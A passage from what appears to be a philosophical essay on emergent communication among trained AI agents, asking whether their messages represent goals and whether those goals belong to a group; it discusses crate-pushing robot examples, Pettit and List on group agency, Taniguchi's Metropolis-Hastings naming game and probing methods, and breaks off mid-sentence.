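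It is also unclear which outcome "BLUE" selects. Goal locations always coincided with landmarks, so the message could direct the receiver to the landmark itself or to the place where it stands. Birch calls the general difficulty the partition problem. Any account of content must first divide the world into states, and there is no agreed way to do this. Birch considers treating two states as the same if their payoffs never differ. By that rule, if landmarks never moved during training, there is no fact about which of the two the message meant. Moving the blue landmark after the request would show whether the receiver goes to the landmark or to its original location, but only for a situation that training never covered.

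The message can meet all three conditions and still be a report. Suppose the blue agent's goal involves the red landmark, but it sends BLUE by mistake and the green agent goes to the blue landmark. The green agent has carried out the instruction, but the message was wrong about the sender's goal. If the blue agent sends the right symbol but something blocks the green agent's way, the report is true but the instruction isn't carried out. The report and the instruction both help explain how the pair can fail, so Millikan's double reading fits this message better than treating it as only one of the two.

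### Whether such signals are too simple

Birch suspects that many philosophers would accept that alarm calls carry information but deny that they represent anything in the way sentences do. The same doubt applies to two symbols passed between small neural networks. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, acknowledges that many accounts of mental representation would exclude such signals because they are more like simple sensory states than mental maps.

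Mann replies that these signals should at least count as candidates for representations. When a receiver does better by relying on a signal, we have to explain the improvement by how the signal relates to something beyond itself. The signal's truth condition is the state that must hold for the receiver's act to succeed. We can then decide whether a representation must meet further requirements. Shea and colleagues similarly allow that functional content may be only a precursor of the meaning found in language and thought.

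A lack of grammar is a weaker objection. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that sender-receiver models can also explain grammar, in terms of which features of a signal's structure the receiver uses. They call signals that share parts composite if the order of the parts doesn't matter, and combinatorial if it does. In Mordatch and Abbeel's three-agent worlds, the order of symbols varied and each symbol contributed independently, so the requests look composite, with more structure than a single alarm call but less than a sentence.

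Describing the agents' behaviour in terms of goals is useful even if the networks' weights fully explain each movement. It is hard to work out from a large network's weights what an agent will do from a new starting position. But if BLUE directs the agent to the blue landmark, we can predict that it will head to that landmark from there, and we can test the prediction. Passing the test would not show that the agent can reason about goals, because an agent following a rule as simple as "approach anything blue once you hear BLUE" would also pass.

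A receiver that used the same message for different purposes would be stronger evidence that the message represents a goal. If it understood "GOTO, BLUE" as another agent's goal, it might comply, keep clear of the blue landmark, or prepare for what would happen there, depending on its own task. Mordatch and Abbeel's training rewarded agents for guessing goals, but otherwise gave receivers little reason to do anything with a request except carry it out.

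## Whether the representation belongs to the group or to its members

Suppose that "GOTO, BLUE" does represent a goal when the blue agent sends it to the green one. The goal might still be the blue agent's alone, and the message only a way of getting help. To show that the pair has the goal takes a further argument, and the most natural one has four premises:

1. The messages carry the goal, in the demanding sense that they direct a receiver to an outcome.
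2. The receivers act on what the messages carry.
3. The exchange exists because it brings about a joint outcome. Training kept these signals and responses because together they raised the shared reward.
4. A signal that meets these conditions represents a goal of the group that produces the outcome, and not only a goal of the members who exchange it.

If all four are true, the messages represent a goal of the group.

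Premise 1 fails for signals that only coordinate. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, gives the example of a cox who calls the stroke for two rowers. It doesn't matter when they row, as long as they row at the same time, and the cox has no information that they lack. The calls help move the boat but carry no information about where it should go. Premise 2 fails for the matrix-game agents of Lowe and colleagues, whose messages predicted their own actions but influenced hardly any other agents. Premise 3 is in doubt for Mordatch and Abbeel's agents, because the extra reward for guessing goals may have helped keep their signals in use.

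Experiments can settle these points. Premise 4 is different, because two people could agree on everything the agents do and still disagree about whose goal it is. Separating the places where a goal could be makes the dispute easier to follow.

### Four arrangements

Two robots, P and Q, move crates around a warehouse floor divided into rows and columns. A crate could end up in the north-east corner in at least four ways:

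- *One member directs.* At the start, a screen that only P can see shows where the crate belongs. Q does all the pushing. P watches the crate and sends Q a direction at each step until the crate reaches the corner.
- *Every member has a copy.* Both robots see the screen, or P sends the destination once and Q stores it. Then both push.
- *Each member has a part.* P's screen shows only the column and Q's only the row. But P can push only north or south, and Q only east or west, so each has to steer the other. P signals to Q when to push east, when to push west and when to stop, and Q steers P north and south in the same way.
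- *No member has it.* There are no screens and no messages. P has learned to push any crate east until a wall stops it, and Q to push any crate north until a wall stops it. Each habit survived training because, given the other robot's habit, it raised the reward.

Video of the crate might look much the same in all four cases. In the cases with screens, a different display would have sent the crate somewhere else. The robots without screens have a single destination, fixed by their habits and the position of the walls.

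Mordatch and Abbeel's requests mostly follow the directing arrangement, though the blue and green agents can direct each other at the same time. In the foraging game of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, the goal is to pick up the better of two items, and each agent starts with only a part because it sees one item's score. The parts have to be combined somewhere, and an agent that learns its partner's score can compare the two and then has the whole goal. The crate robots avoid this only because their parts are combined in the position of the crate. Even there, P could work out the full destination afterwards if it remembered the row where Q told it to stop.

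Two agents can each have a copy of a goal without pursuing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes two people who each intend that they paint the house together, although one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. The philosopher Michael Bratman denies that they share an intention, because each must also intend that their plans fit together and be ready to adjust if the plans conflict. Similarly, two robots with the same destination on their screens could jam the crate against a pillar because one planned to pass the pillar on the left and the other on the right.

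A group could have a goal that its members don't share. The encyclopedia's example is a graduate student whose research is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. If the country is an agent with that goal, the student is part of that agent but may care only about a career and a mortgage. People who act together, by contrast, are each committed to what they are doing, but they can apparently share a goal without forming a further agent. So evidence that every robot has stored the destination supports only the claim that the robots share a goal.

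### Pettit's test for a group agent

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) begins by requiring any agent to pursue a goal and to keep pursuing it when circumstances change. A sunflower that turns to face the sun doesn't qualify, because it adjusts to almost nothing except the sun's angle. Pettit's example of a very simple agent is a robot that keeps the objects on a table upright. When it detects a bottle on its side, it tries to stand the bottle up, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape and position. An unmet goal must therefore prompt correction, and representations of the surroundings must guide how the system makes it. These conditions resemble those for directive content, but here the whole group has to meet them.

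Acting together once is not enough for a representation to belong to the group. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done as a group if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, church or club has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, and these can stay in place when its members change.

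Some of the four pairs of robots do better than others when something goes wrong. The last column of the table shows how each pair does when P breaks down halfway through, after the screens have gone dark, and an identically trained robot replaces it.

| Arrangement | Someone moves the crate off course | A pallet blocks the direct route | A new robot replaces P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member directs | P sends new directions and Q pushes the crate back | P can direct Q round it | The pair loses the goal |
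| Every member has a copy | Either robot can push the crate back | Each can plan a way round, but the plans may clash | Q still has the goal |
| Each member has a part | P corrects the column through Q, and Q the row through P | A detour may require a robot to tolerate moves away from its own column or row | The pair keeps only the row |
| No member has it | The habits return the crate to the corner | The crate may stay stuck | The pair carries on as before |

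All four pairs return a displaced crate to the corner, so correction alone is weak evidence that anything represents the corner. The pallet is a better test. The robots with fixed habits are more like the sunflower, because they can handle a crate that starts anywhere but not a blocked path.

The directing pair passes both parts of the test about as well as a single robot could, but it seems wrong to credit the pair with a goal beyond P's. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) makes a similar point about a group run by a dictator, where the group's attitudes are just the dictator's. The correction does need both robots, since P detects the error and Q removes it, but a person steering a wheelbarrow also needs the wheelbarrow, and the goal is still only the person's. Pettit's test can show that a system behaves like an agent, but not which part of it has the goal.

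Mordatch and Abbeel's agents showed some flexibility, since they reached their goals from random starting positions. But when requests conflicted, the agents averaged them, whereas a company would usually have some procedure for deciding which instruction to follow.

Pettit reserves the term "group agent" for groups of human beings who knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, accept a person or procedure as its voice, and can make commitments through that voice. Even a very flexible team of robots would not qualify. But Pettit also recognises "organic" agents, such as ant colonies and beehives. Their members are agents in their own right, and each follows more or less mechanical routines that together keep the colony going as nest sites, food and enemies change. Trained robots fit this description much better. On this view, a group could be an agent even if its members exchanged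 no messages about its goal. Pettit suggests that even a flock of birds might sometimes qualify, if each bird simply tends to move towards food and stay near its neighbours. So passing the test does not establish premise 1, just as premises 1 to 3 do not guarantee that a team passes the test.

### The objection that a group's goal is redundant

Premise 4 is an inference from a joint outcome to a goal that belongs to the group. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig rejects this kind of inference. In distributed cognition, several agents use their knowledge and skills to solve a problem together. Group-level cognition would require the group itself to have mental states, in addition to those of its members. Ludwig argues that when we credit a group with solving a problem, we need only suppose that several agents produced the outcome, even if none of them could have produced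 it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he analyses sentences about joint action in the same way. "P and Q moved the crate" is true if there was one event of moving the crate and both robots were agents of it, which doesn't require the group to be a third agent.

Ludwig mainly criticizes an argument by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, who treat a group's ability to solve problems that no member can solve as evidence of group-level cognition. One of their examples is the network of paths that people wear across the lawns between university buildings. Each walker compromises between the shortest route and the routes that others have already worn, which are easier to follow. If fresh tracks are visible enough and fade fast enough, the network comes close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings. Finding that shortest network is a hard computational problem that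 no walker is trying to solve.

The lawn is a larger version of the case of the robots without screens. In both, separate habits produce a stable result. If that result shows that the walkers have a goal as a group, then the robots have one too, and having a group goal implies almost nothing about what happens inside the group. A division of labour doesn't make the case much stronger. Ludwig points out that co-authors don't think as a group just because they divide the chapters of a book among themselves.

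Moen bases a similar objection on parsimony. We should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to understand its behaviour, so if the members' attitudes explain what a group does, group attitudes add nothing to the explanation. This objection seems to apply to all the crate robots. P's goal explains the directing pair, and two copies of the goal, two half-goals or two habits explain the other pairs.

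Christian List and Philip Pettit answer that a group can reach conclusions that its members reject. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* discusses an example with two panels of experts that can easily be adapted to two robots, P and Q. Suppose a fixed rule lets P decide whether the loading dock is open and Q decide whether an open dock means that the crate should go there. The pair then acts on whatever follows from the two decisions.

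| | The dock is open | If the dock is open, the crate should go there | The crate should go to the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's judgment | Yes | No | No |
| Q's judgment | No | Yes | No |
| The pair's judgment | Yes (P decides) | Yes (Q decides) | Yes (by inference) |

Each robot is consistent and would leave the crate where it is, but the pair takes it to the dock. List and Pettit conclude from the way groups handle such conflicts that a well-organised group can have a mind of its own. The example refutes the simplest form of the redundancy objection, which holds that a group's judgment is always a copy of some member's. Moen draws the opposite conclusion to List and Pettit, arguing that an observer who treated the pair as a single agent would expect it to agree with its unanimous members, and would have to look at the members and the rule to understand what it did. Moen considers the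 rule part of the setting in which members act, not part of a group mind.

Moen's main argument, though, concerns members who misreport what they believe. In one example, all three members of a political party accept that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose any policy to cut emissions, so they vote against the claim about warming because accepting it might commit the party to such a policy. The party then denies something that all its members believe, and only the private aims of those two members explain why. List and Pettit reply that a group can try to remove the incentive to misreport, but Moen considers this an idealisation that real people seldom live up to.

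A shared reward roughly provides what List and Pettit ask for. An agent whose only reward is the team's score has nothing to gain from a lie that lowers that score. In Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, for example, an agent disclosed its hidden values only when it shared a reward with the other agent. Moen also argues that we can't compare a group's members to neurons, because people act strategically and neurons don't. Agents with a shared reward are closer to neurons in this respect, so much of Moen's case against human group agents does not apply to them.

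The appeal to parsimony remains, and it is hard to know how far to take it. If we drop the pair's goal because the robots' goals explain everything, perhaps we should also drop the robots' goals, since their weights explain everything. Moen has a principled reason to stop at the members, because a group consists of agents and an individual does not. But Moen also accepts that explanations at different levels can complement each other, and that treating a group as an agent can be useful for predicting its behaviour, much as theorists of international relations treat states.

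A goal of the group would do more than this if it let us predict something that the members' goals did not, or if its predictions stayed correct when the members' roles changed. Suppose that the robots with half-goals met the pallet, and P stopped correcting the column whenever Q needed room for a detour. We would expect this if the goal was to reach the corner, but P's half-goal would lead us to expect P to keep steering the crate back to its column. We could still explain P's behavior by giving P a more complicated policy, but that explanation would have to change if the robots learned to divide the work differently, whereas the goal of reaching the corner would still apply. List and Pettit defend group agents on similar grounds, since a person can behave reliably despite differences in the state of their neurons. None of the experiments on emergent communication described so far tested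 for a pattern like this.

### The parity argument

Godfrey-Smith's work gives a reason to think that a message from P to Q may not be only P's way of informing Q. In a Lewis game, the sender detects the state of the world and the receiver acts, and the two must coordinate the action with what was detected. An animal's body faces the same problem with its senses and muscles. The model can therefore describe signals within an organism as well as signals between organisms. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that Millikan's theory also covers both cases, since the producer and the consumer of a representation may be in one head or be different agents. They conclude that internal and external representations may deserve the same treatment, with neither kind more basic.

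If signals between cells can be an organism's representations, then passing between a group's members does not stop a message from being the group's representation. This comparison is better than the one with paths on a lawn because it concerns how the signals work, not just what the system achieves.

But it only removes an objection to premise 4. The model's standard example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The sexton and Paul Revere, who was watching for the signal, wanted the same outcome, and the lanterns were meant to help bring it about. Hardly anyone would infer that the lanterns represented a goal of a larger agent made up of the two men. So if an organism's internal signals belong to the organism, something other than the signalling must explain why.

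Common interest might be what makes a representation belong to the group. The parts of an organism rarely conflict, and a shared reward removes conflict from a team by design. But the sexton and Revere also had a common interest, so it can't be sufficient. Nor are informative signals a reliable sign of common interest. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report a computer search of several hundred thousand games with three states, in which how far sender and receiver agreed about the best acts was a good predictor of whether informative signals could persist. Opposed interests usually destroy communication, but in a small number of these games informative signals persisted at an equilibrium even though the two ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, no such equilibrium appears to be possible, though Planer and Godfrey-Smith know of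 no proof. Even then, models of evolving populations can produce codes that keep shifting, and the signals can still carry some information as they shift.

Integration is a better candidate, but it poses a problem for the parity argument. The clearest senders and receivers are separate agents with a passive signal between them that takes little effort to produce, such as a lantern. Hormones are fairly similar to such signals, but neurons combine signals and generate new activity as well as relaying them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith stress that a receiver is not just everything that happens downstream of a signal. In a brain it is often hard to say where the sender ends and the signal begins, and some researchers take this as a reason to deny that brains contain representations at all.

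The same trade-off applies to a trained team. If its agents exchange discrete symbols and learn separately, we can identify the messages, but the team resembles the sexton and Revere. If they exchange vectors and error signals flow between them during training, Lazaridou and Baroni's description of the team as one large network fits better. That makes it easier to attribute a goal to the whole team, but harder to maintain that its members are sending each other messages. The parity argument works best for a team that is tightly integrated but still has distinct senders and receivers.

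Memory may show that a message between agents can express a plan belonging to the whole they make up. Godfrey-Smith treats memory as sending messages from an earlier self to a later one. The clearest cases are notes and diaries, which one stage of a person writes and another reads. Each stage has a full set of beliefs and desires, and two stages can disagree, for example about whether to have another drink. Still, a note that reads "finish the report by Friday" expresses the person's plan, not only that of the stage that wrote it. This also gives some reason to doubt Moen's claim that individuals, unlike groups, do not consist of agents.

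The note is presumably the person's own because the later self inherits most of the earlier self's memories, aims and unfinished business, and can revise the plan as well as carry it out. Q gets only the message from P. If both robots ran the same network, they would have the same dispositions, but each would still have its own observations and its own record of past events. A closer parallel would be a team in which any member could take over the goal from another, notice that it was unmet and change it on behalf of the rest. The path-finding agents of Vyaltsev and colleagues slightly resemble such a team, since each revises its intended move in response to its neighbours' intentions before any of them acts. But they settle only their next moves together, and each agent keeps its own destination throughout.

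## The argument that messages are a variable inferred by the group

Collective predictive coding is the most developed attempt to state the parity argument mathematically. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain builds internal representations to predict what its senses will pick up. Tadahiro Taniguchi extends this theory to communities. He hypothesizes that agents that each observe only part of the world settle on symbols that help predict what all of them observe, so the symbols represent the world for the community as internal states do for a brain. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2023), along with a game that shows how it could work.

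Suppose two robots, P and Q, look at the same piece of fruit from opposite sides. Each has its own observation o, which is an image, and its own internal state z, a short description that it infers from the image. One shared variable w, the fruit's name, links the robots. The model describes how the images could arise from the name:

p(w, z_P, z_Q, o_P, o_Q) = p(w) p(z_P|w) p(o_P|z_P) p(z_Q|w) p(o_Q|z_Q).

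Inference runs the other way, from the images to the internal states and then to the name.

A model of the same form can describe a single robot that combines sight and hearing, with w as the robot's own representation of the object. Taniguchi and colleagues remark that if two agents' brains were connected, w would be an internal state of the connected brain. But P cannot access z_Q and Q cannot access z_P, so neither can directly compute which names fit both views.

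### The naming game step by step

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is a standard way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to compute. It proposes values at random and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes every value occur with the right frequency in the long run. In the naming game, one agent makes the proposals and the other applies the rule:

1. *Perceive.* Both agents look at the same object, and each infers its internal state.
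2. *Propose.* The speaker draws a name at random from p(w|z_Sp), so names that fit its own view are more likely.
3. *Accept or reject.* The listener compares the proposed name w_Sp with the name w_Li that it currently holds for the object. It switches to the proposed name with probability r = min(1, p(z_Li|w_Sp) / p(z_Li|w_Li)).
4. *Learn.* After a pass through all the objects, the listener updates its categories, meaning what each name predicts about its own internal states, and its perception. The agents then swap roles.

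Nobody rewards the agents for communicating. They learn only to predict their own observations, which sets them apart from the agents in Lewis games.

Suppose there are three equally common names. The table shows how probable each name is for the fruit, given one robot's view or both robots' views.

| Name | P's view alone | Q's view alone | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 62% |
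| C | 10% | 50% | 19% |

P speaks, and Q currently calls the fruit C. If P proposes B, Q accepts with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and if P proposes A, with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Once Q holds B, it accepts C whenever P proposes it, which happens in a tenth of rounds. P proposes A in half the rounds, and Q accepts it a quarter of the time. Over many rounds, Q holds B 62% of the time, matching the last column.

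P's evidence favors A and Q's favors C, so neither robot would have chosen B on its own, but B is the only name that fits both robots' evidence reasonably well. If Q accepted every proposal, its choices would reflect only P's evidence, and it would hold A half the time.

The rule works because p(w|z_P, z_Q) is proportional to p(w|z_P) × p(z_Q|w). P's proposals already occur in proportion to the first factor, so Q's decisions only have to account for the second, which depends only on Q.

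### What the theorem guarantees

Taniguchi and colleagues state as a theorem that the game is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler of P(w, z, θ, φ | o), where θ is what the agents have learned about perception, φ is what they have learned about categories, and o contains both agents' observations. In the long run, the frequency of each name should therefore match the probability that an observer who saw both images would give it, even though neither agent sees the other's image.

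The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents use the same name at the same time. Each robot stores its own current name and changes it only when listening. If the robots' categories and internal states stay fixed, the two stored names in the example vary independently and match only 45% of the time. Agreement has to come from clearer evidence and from learning.

It is also unclear how far the theorem extends. The proof treats the name as one variable, but each robot learns its categories from its own stored name, and the two names can differ. Later papers are more cautious. *Atom as an Agent* (Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2026) states the two-agent result for fixed observations and model parameters. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) says that its experiments do not establish general convergence when the agents keep learning.

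The game worked well in the 2023 experiments. One agent saw handwritten digits or photographs of fruit and vegetables, and the other saw the same images rotated. The table shows how well each agent's categories matched the true ones and how well the agents agreed on names. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Method | Digits: categories (two agents) | Digits: agreement | Fruit: categories (two agents) | Fruit: agreement |
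|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Listener accepts every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Central sampler with access to both agents | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Exchanging names improved each agent's categories, making them nearly as good as a central sampler's. Much of the benefit came from the listener's ability to reject names.

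The game assumes joint attention, meaning that the listener already knows which object the speaker is naming. It also assumes that listeners follow the acceptance rule, so an agent that stubbornly preferred its own names would spoil the result. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, cite an experiment in which the rule predicted well whether people accepted names, but they call it an open question whether human communication performs this kind of inference.

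The 2023 model also assumes the shared variable itself. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa try to derive it from joint attention. If two agents look at the same object, their internal states become correlated. Suppose objects are cups half the time and balls half the time, and both agents always recognise them. Both will be in their "cup" state half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they were looking at unrelated objects. The logarithm of this ratio, log₂ (0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit, measures how strongly that pair of states suggests a common object. When the world's objects fall into categories, the category can account for much of the correlation and so can serve as w. It doesn't capture finer correlations, such as those between two views of one unusually large cup. The derivation yields only a candidate for a symbol, because the agents still have to match their names by interacting.

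### More than two agents

*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the game by letting a group act as the speaker. With three agents, the first two play the ordinary game for T rounds, then propose the name they end with to the third, which accepts or rejects it based on its own evidence. With four agents, the first three produce the proposal in this way, and so on. The paper proves that the names converge to the distribution given all the agents' evidence as T goes to infinity.

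The number of exchanges per object grows as T^(N−1) for N agents. If T is 10, four agents need on the order of 1,000 exchanges and ten agents need on the order of a billion. Setting T to 1 makes the number of exchanges proportional to N, but the guarantee no longer holds.

In one test, four agents had to sort objects into five categories, and each agent could not tell one pair of categories apart. The pair was different for each agent, so together they had the information to separate all five. Their categories scored 0.88 to 0.92 for agreement with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 without communication. The distribution of names matched a central sampler's by 96%. The version with T = 1 scored slightly higher on categories.

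The results were less striking with photographs of household objects, where the agents' categories scored about 0.60 with the game and 0.50 to 0.55 without communication. Agents that accepted every name agreed perfectly, but their categories scored only 0.47. A group can therefore share a vocabulary completely and still classify objects worse than its members would alone. This matters for the claim that a shared symbol is a group's representation of the world, because agreement alone doesn't show that the group has combined its evidence.

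### From naming objects to planning actions

So far w has been a category of object. Nakamura, Taniguchi and Taniguchi (2023), in *Control as Probabilistic Inference as an Emergent Communication Mechanism*, use the game to infer messages from planned actions. Their method, control as inference, treats planning as a probability problem. Each time step has an "optimality" variable, which equals 1 with a probability proportional to e raised to the reward. The planner includes the goal by assuming success at every step, so that all these variables equal 1, and infers which states and actions would fit that assumption.

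Two agents move on a grid of eight cells, and each has its own goal cell. They must move at every step, so the best they can do is to keep entering and leaving their goals without colliding. Each agent has an optimality variable for its own goal. A third variable concerns the pair and equals 1 unless the agents collide. The agents then alternate between two steps:

- *Planning.* Each agent infers its best path, given its own goal and the current messages.
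- *Communication.* The agents propose and accept or reject a message for each time step, based on their planned positions and on the assumption that they do not collide.

The agents learned what the 32 possible messages meant from 200 steps of random movement. Some messages came to mean that both agents were in the same cell, where the pair had a low probability of success, and others that they were in different cells, where the probability was high. Without communication, the planned paths collided at five of ten steps. After three exchanges they collided at only two, though one agent also reached its goal less often. Ten exchanges did not reduce the collisions further. Nakamura and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and a single small task cannot show how well the method would scale.

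A message in this model carries more than information about where the agents are. It comes from a distribution that assumes the pair succeeds, and each agent changes its plan to fit the message, so the content is close to directive. But each agent's destination remains in its own optimality variable, and the other agent never receives it as such. Their shared aim of avoiding collisions never varies, so the messages carry 0 bits about it. The designers supplied these aims, and the pair jointly infers a way to satisfy them.

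Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues generalise the pair's optimality variable to any group reward. They write that the optimal plan can then be inferred "as if the two-agent system acts as a single agent". However, the group reward depends on both agents' states and actions, and neither agent can observe the other's, so each learns its own approximation from its own state and action. In the crate robot example, this seems to correspond to every robot having its own copy of the goal, with the added risk that the copies differ.

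In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) study a task in which two agents together move a point to trace a star-shaped curve. One agent sees the point's horizontal position exactly and its vertical position coarsely, and the other sees the reverse. Each controls movement along one diagonal, so both coordinates depend on both agents. Each agent learns a world model, which predicts how its observations will change, and sends messages made of two real numbers. Training makes the agents' messages about the same moment more similar and messages about different moments less similar, without giving either agent access to the other's internal state.

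When their views were limited, agents coordinated better if they had learned to communicate than if they had trained without communication, but worse than a centralised model that computed one message from both agents' internal states. The advantage of communication grew as the views became coarser. Stopping the exchange of messages after training made a consistent difference only in the extreme case, where each agent saw just one coordinate.

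The decentralised model's messages tracked the point's position more closely than the centralised model's did, even though the centralised model coordinated better. Nomura and colleagues suggest that the agents' policies used the information poorly because the agents learned only by imitating expert demonstrations and never experienced failure.

The messages therefore give the pair a better estimate of where the point is. The goal of where to move it is in the agents' policies, not in the messages, because the curve was the same in every trial and the agents learned to follow it by copying the experts.

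### From a shared inference to a shared goal

Taniguchi has made stronger claims about groups than these experiments require. *System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, 2025) adds collective intelligence as a "System 3" to the division between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) argues that we can view a collective coupled by language as a single entity performing active inference, and calls it a "super-cognitive system". Active inference is an extension of predictive coding in which an agent also acts to make its predictions come true. If a group literally did this, it would have something like goals, which would be the observations it expects and works to bring about.

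The mathematics supports less than that. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues say that the group minimises a collective free energy,

F = D[q(m|z) ‖ p(m)] + Σ_k { −E[log p(x_k|z_k, a_k)] + D[q(z_k|x_k, a_k) ‖ p(z_k|m, a_k)] }.

Here m is the shared message, z stands for all the agents' internal states, and x_k, z_k and a_k are agent k's observation, internal state and action. D measures how far one distribution is from another, q is the distribution the agents infer, and E is an average over q. The first term is a penalty for encoding the agents' states in a message. The terms in the sum are each agent's prediction error and the distance between its internal state and the state predicted from the message. The actions appear only as given conditions, so minimising F improves the predictions for whatever actions the agents take but does not select those actions.

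The 2026 derivation from joint attention also leaves out action selection, and Taniguchi and colleagues say it does not explain how shared goals or communicative intentions arise. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues also acknowledge that direct evidence for their larger hypothesis about language is limited, and that the framework does not fully address pragmatics, the study of how speakers use language. Requests and commands belong to pragmatics, so an account of messages about goals would have to address it.

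Even a very simple system can also be viewed as a single agent. Hashimoto and Taniguchi treat each of 1,024 atoms in a simulated magnet as an agent that observes only its own spin, up or down. One atom proposes a value for a shared number, and its four neighbours accept or reject the value according to how well it predicts their own spins. The atoms start with random associations between the number and their spins, but after learning, the associations are nearly uniform. An average of the atoms' estimates of the number then closely follows the magnetisation, the overall balance of up and down. Hashimoto and Taniguchi say that we can view the connected agents as a "super-agent".

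Magnetisation is a property of the whole magnet that no single atom can observe, and the procedure recovers it from local exchanges. Yet nobody would conclude that the magnet has a goal. The example is not a strict instance of the theorem, because four neighbours generally do not reproduce the distribution a central calculation would give, as Hashimoto and Taniguchi note. But the same paper also carries out the central calculation, and the magnet has no more of a goal in that case.

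A defender could reply that robots can act on the names they share, whereas the atoms never use the number, because the game ran on saved snapshots in which the spins stayed fixed. This difference is real, but the theorem does not depend on it. P and Q would sample from the same distribution even if they ignored every name once the game was over.

Even when agents act on what they infer, a posterior (a probability distribution updated on evidence) should respond to evidence differently from a goal. Suppose the two warehouse robots jointly infer where a crate is, and someone moves it. Their posterior should shift to the crate's new position. But if their goal is to keep the crate in the north-east corner, the goal should stay the same and the robots should return the crate. The derivation from joint attention has a similar problem, because it starts from an object that causes both agents'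 observations, and a goal that nobody has achieved yet is not an object they can observe.

The model could still apply if the robots had evidence about the goal, such as a blurred screen for each robot showing where the crate belongs. The naming game would then combine the evidence from both screens, and the robots might settle on a corner that neither would have chosen alone, as P and Q settled on B. This would be better evidence of a group-level representation than "GOTO, BLUE", where one agent already had the whole goal and passed it on. It would not fully answer the redundancy objection, since each robot would store the name of the corner after the exchange, and the acceptance rule would explain how the name got there. The name would also only describe what the screens show until the robots used it to guide the crate.

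In Yoshida and Taniguchi's digging game, which also builds on collective predictive coding, the digger does rely on messages about where to go. But only one agent can see the destination, so the two agents have no separate evidence about the goal to combine.

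## Decoding goals from messages

When Cao and colleagues recovered negotiators' hidden values from their messages, they used a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from messages or internal activations. The same method can test whether an agent's messages carry its private goal. Training a probe on messages takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained agents, run many episodes with varying private goals, and record each message together with the sender's goal.
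2. Divide the episodes into a training set and a test set. All the messages from one episode go into the same set, because they share a goal and tend to resemble one another.
3. Fit a classifier q(g|m), which gives each goal g a probability after message m, by minimising the average of −log₂ q(g|m) on the training set.
4. Measure accuracy on the test set and compare it with the accuracy of always naming the commonest goal.

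The average loss on new episodes is at least H(G) − I(G; M), as in Rita and colleagues' game, so it also sets a lower limit on the mutual information. With four equally likely goals, H(G) is 2 bits, so an average loss of 0.5 bits means the messages carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the goal. A failed probe sets no upper limit, because a more flexible probe might succeed.

High accuracy on held-out episodes therefore shows that messages vary with goals, and that this relationship holds in new episodes of the same kind. It does not show why the relationship exists, whether training produced it, or whether any agent uses it.

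*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that raises all three questions. A navigator moves through simulated buildings to find coloured cylinders in a set order. A helper has a map of the cylinders but doesn't know which colour comes next. In one version, each message is a pair of real numbers. The navigator's first message differs by goal colour, and is similar for similar hues. Patel and colleagues interpret such messages as "I am looking for the red goal". In episodes with three cylinders, the navigator found 63% of them with these messages, 28% with random ones and 26% with no helper.

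The exchange clearly helps, and the helper has an obvious use for the colour. But the navigator receives the colour as an input, so its messages might vary with colour even before training. The random-message comparison can't rule this out, because it tests whether the messages are useful, not how they came to depend on the colour.

A probe can succeed for at least four reasons that have little to do with a learned code for goals, and each needs its own control.

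| Possible reason for the probe's success | Control |
|---|---|
| The goal is correlated with something the sender observes, and the message reports that instead | Hold the observation fixed |
| Both the messages and the mix of goals change with the time step | Compare messages from the same step |
| The probe memorises particular cases | Train it on random control labels |
| The network produced the pattern before training | Run the same probe on untrained agents |

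### Goals correlated with observations

Suppose a crate belongs in one of four equally likely corners of the warehouse, and robot P's screen shows which one. P can also see the crate's colour, which is one of four equally common colours. Each colour has its own usual corner, where 85% of its crates go, and the other 15% are split evenly among the remaining corners. P ignores the screen and sends a message naming the colour.

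A probe trained on these messages will predict the right corner 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. To hold the observation fixed, we run new episodes with only red crates and assign the four corners equally often. P now sends the same message every time, so the probe always predicts the same corner and is right in 25% of episodes.

If new episodes are not possible, we can calculate the conditional mutual information from the old ones. For a goal G, a message M and an observation O, it is

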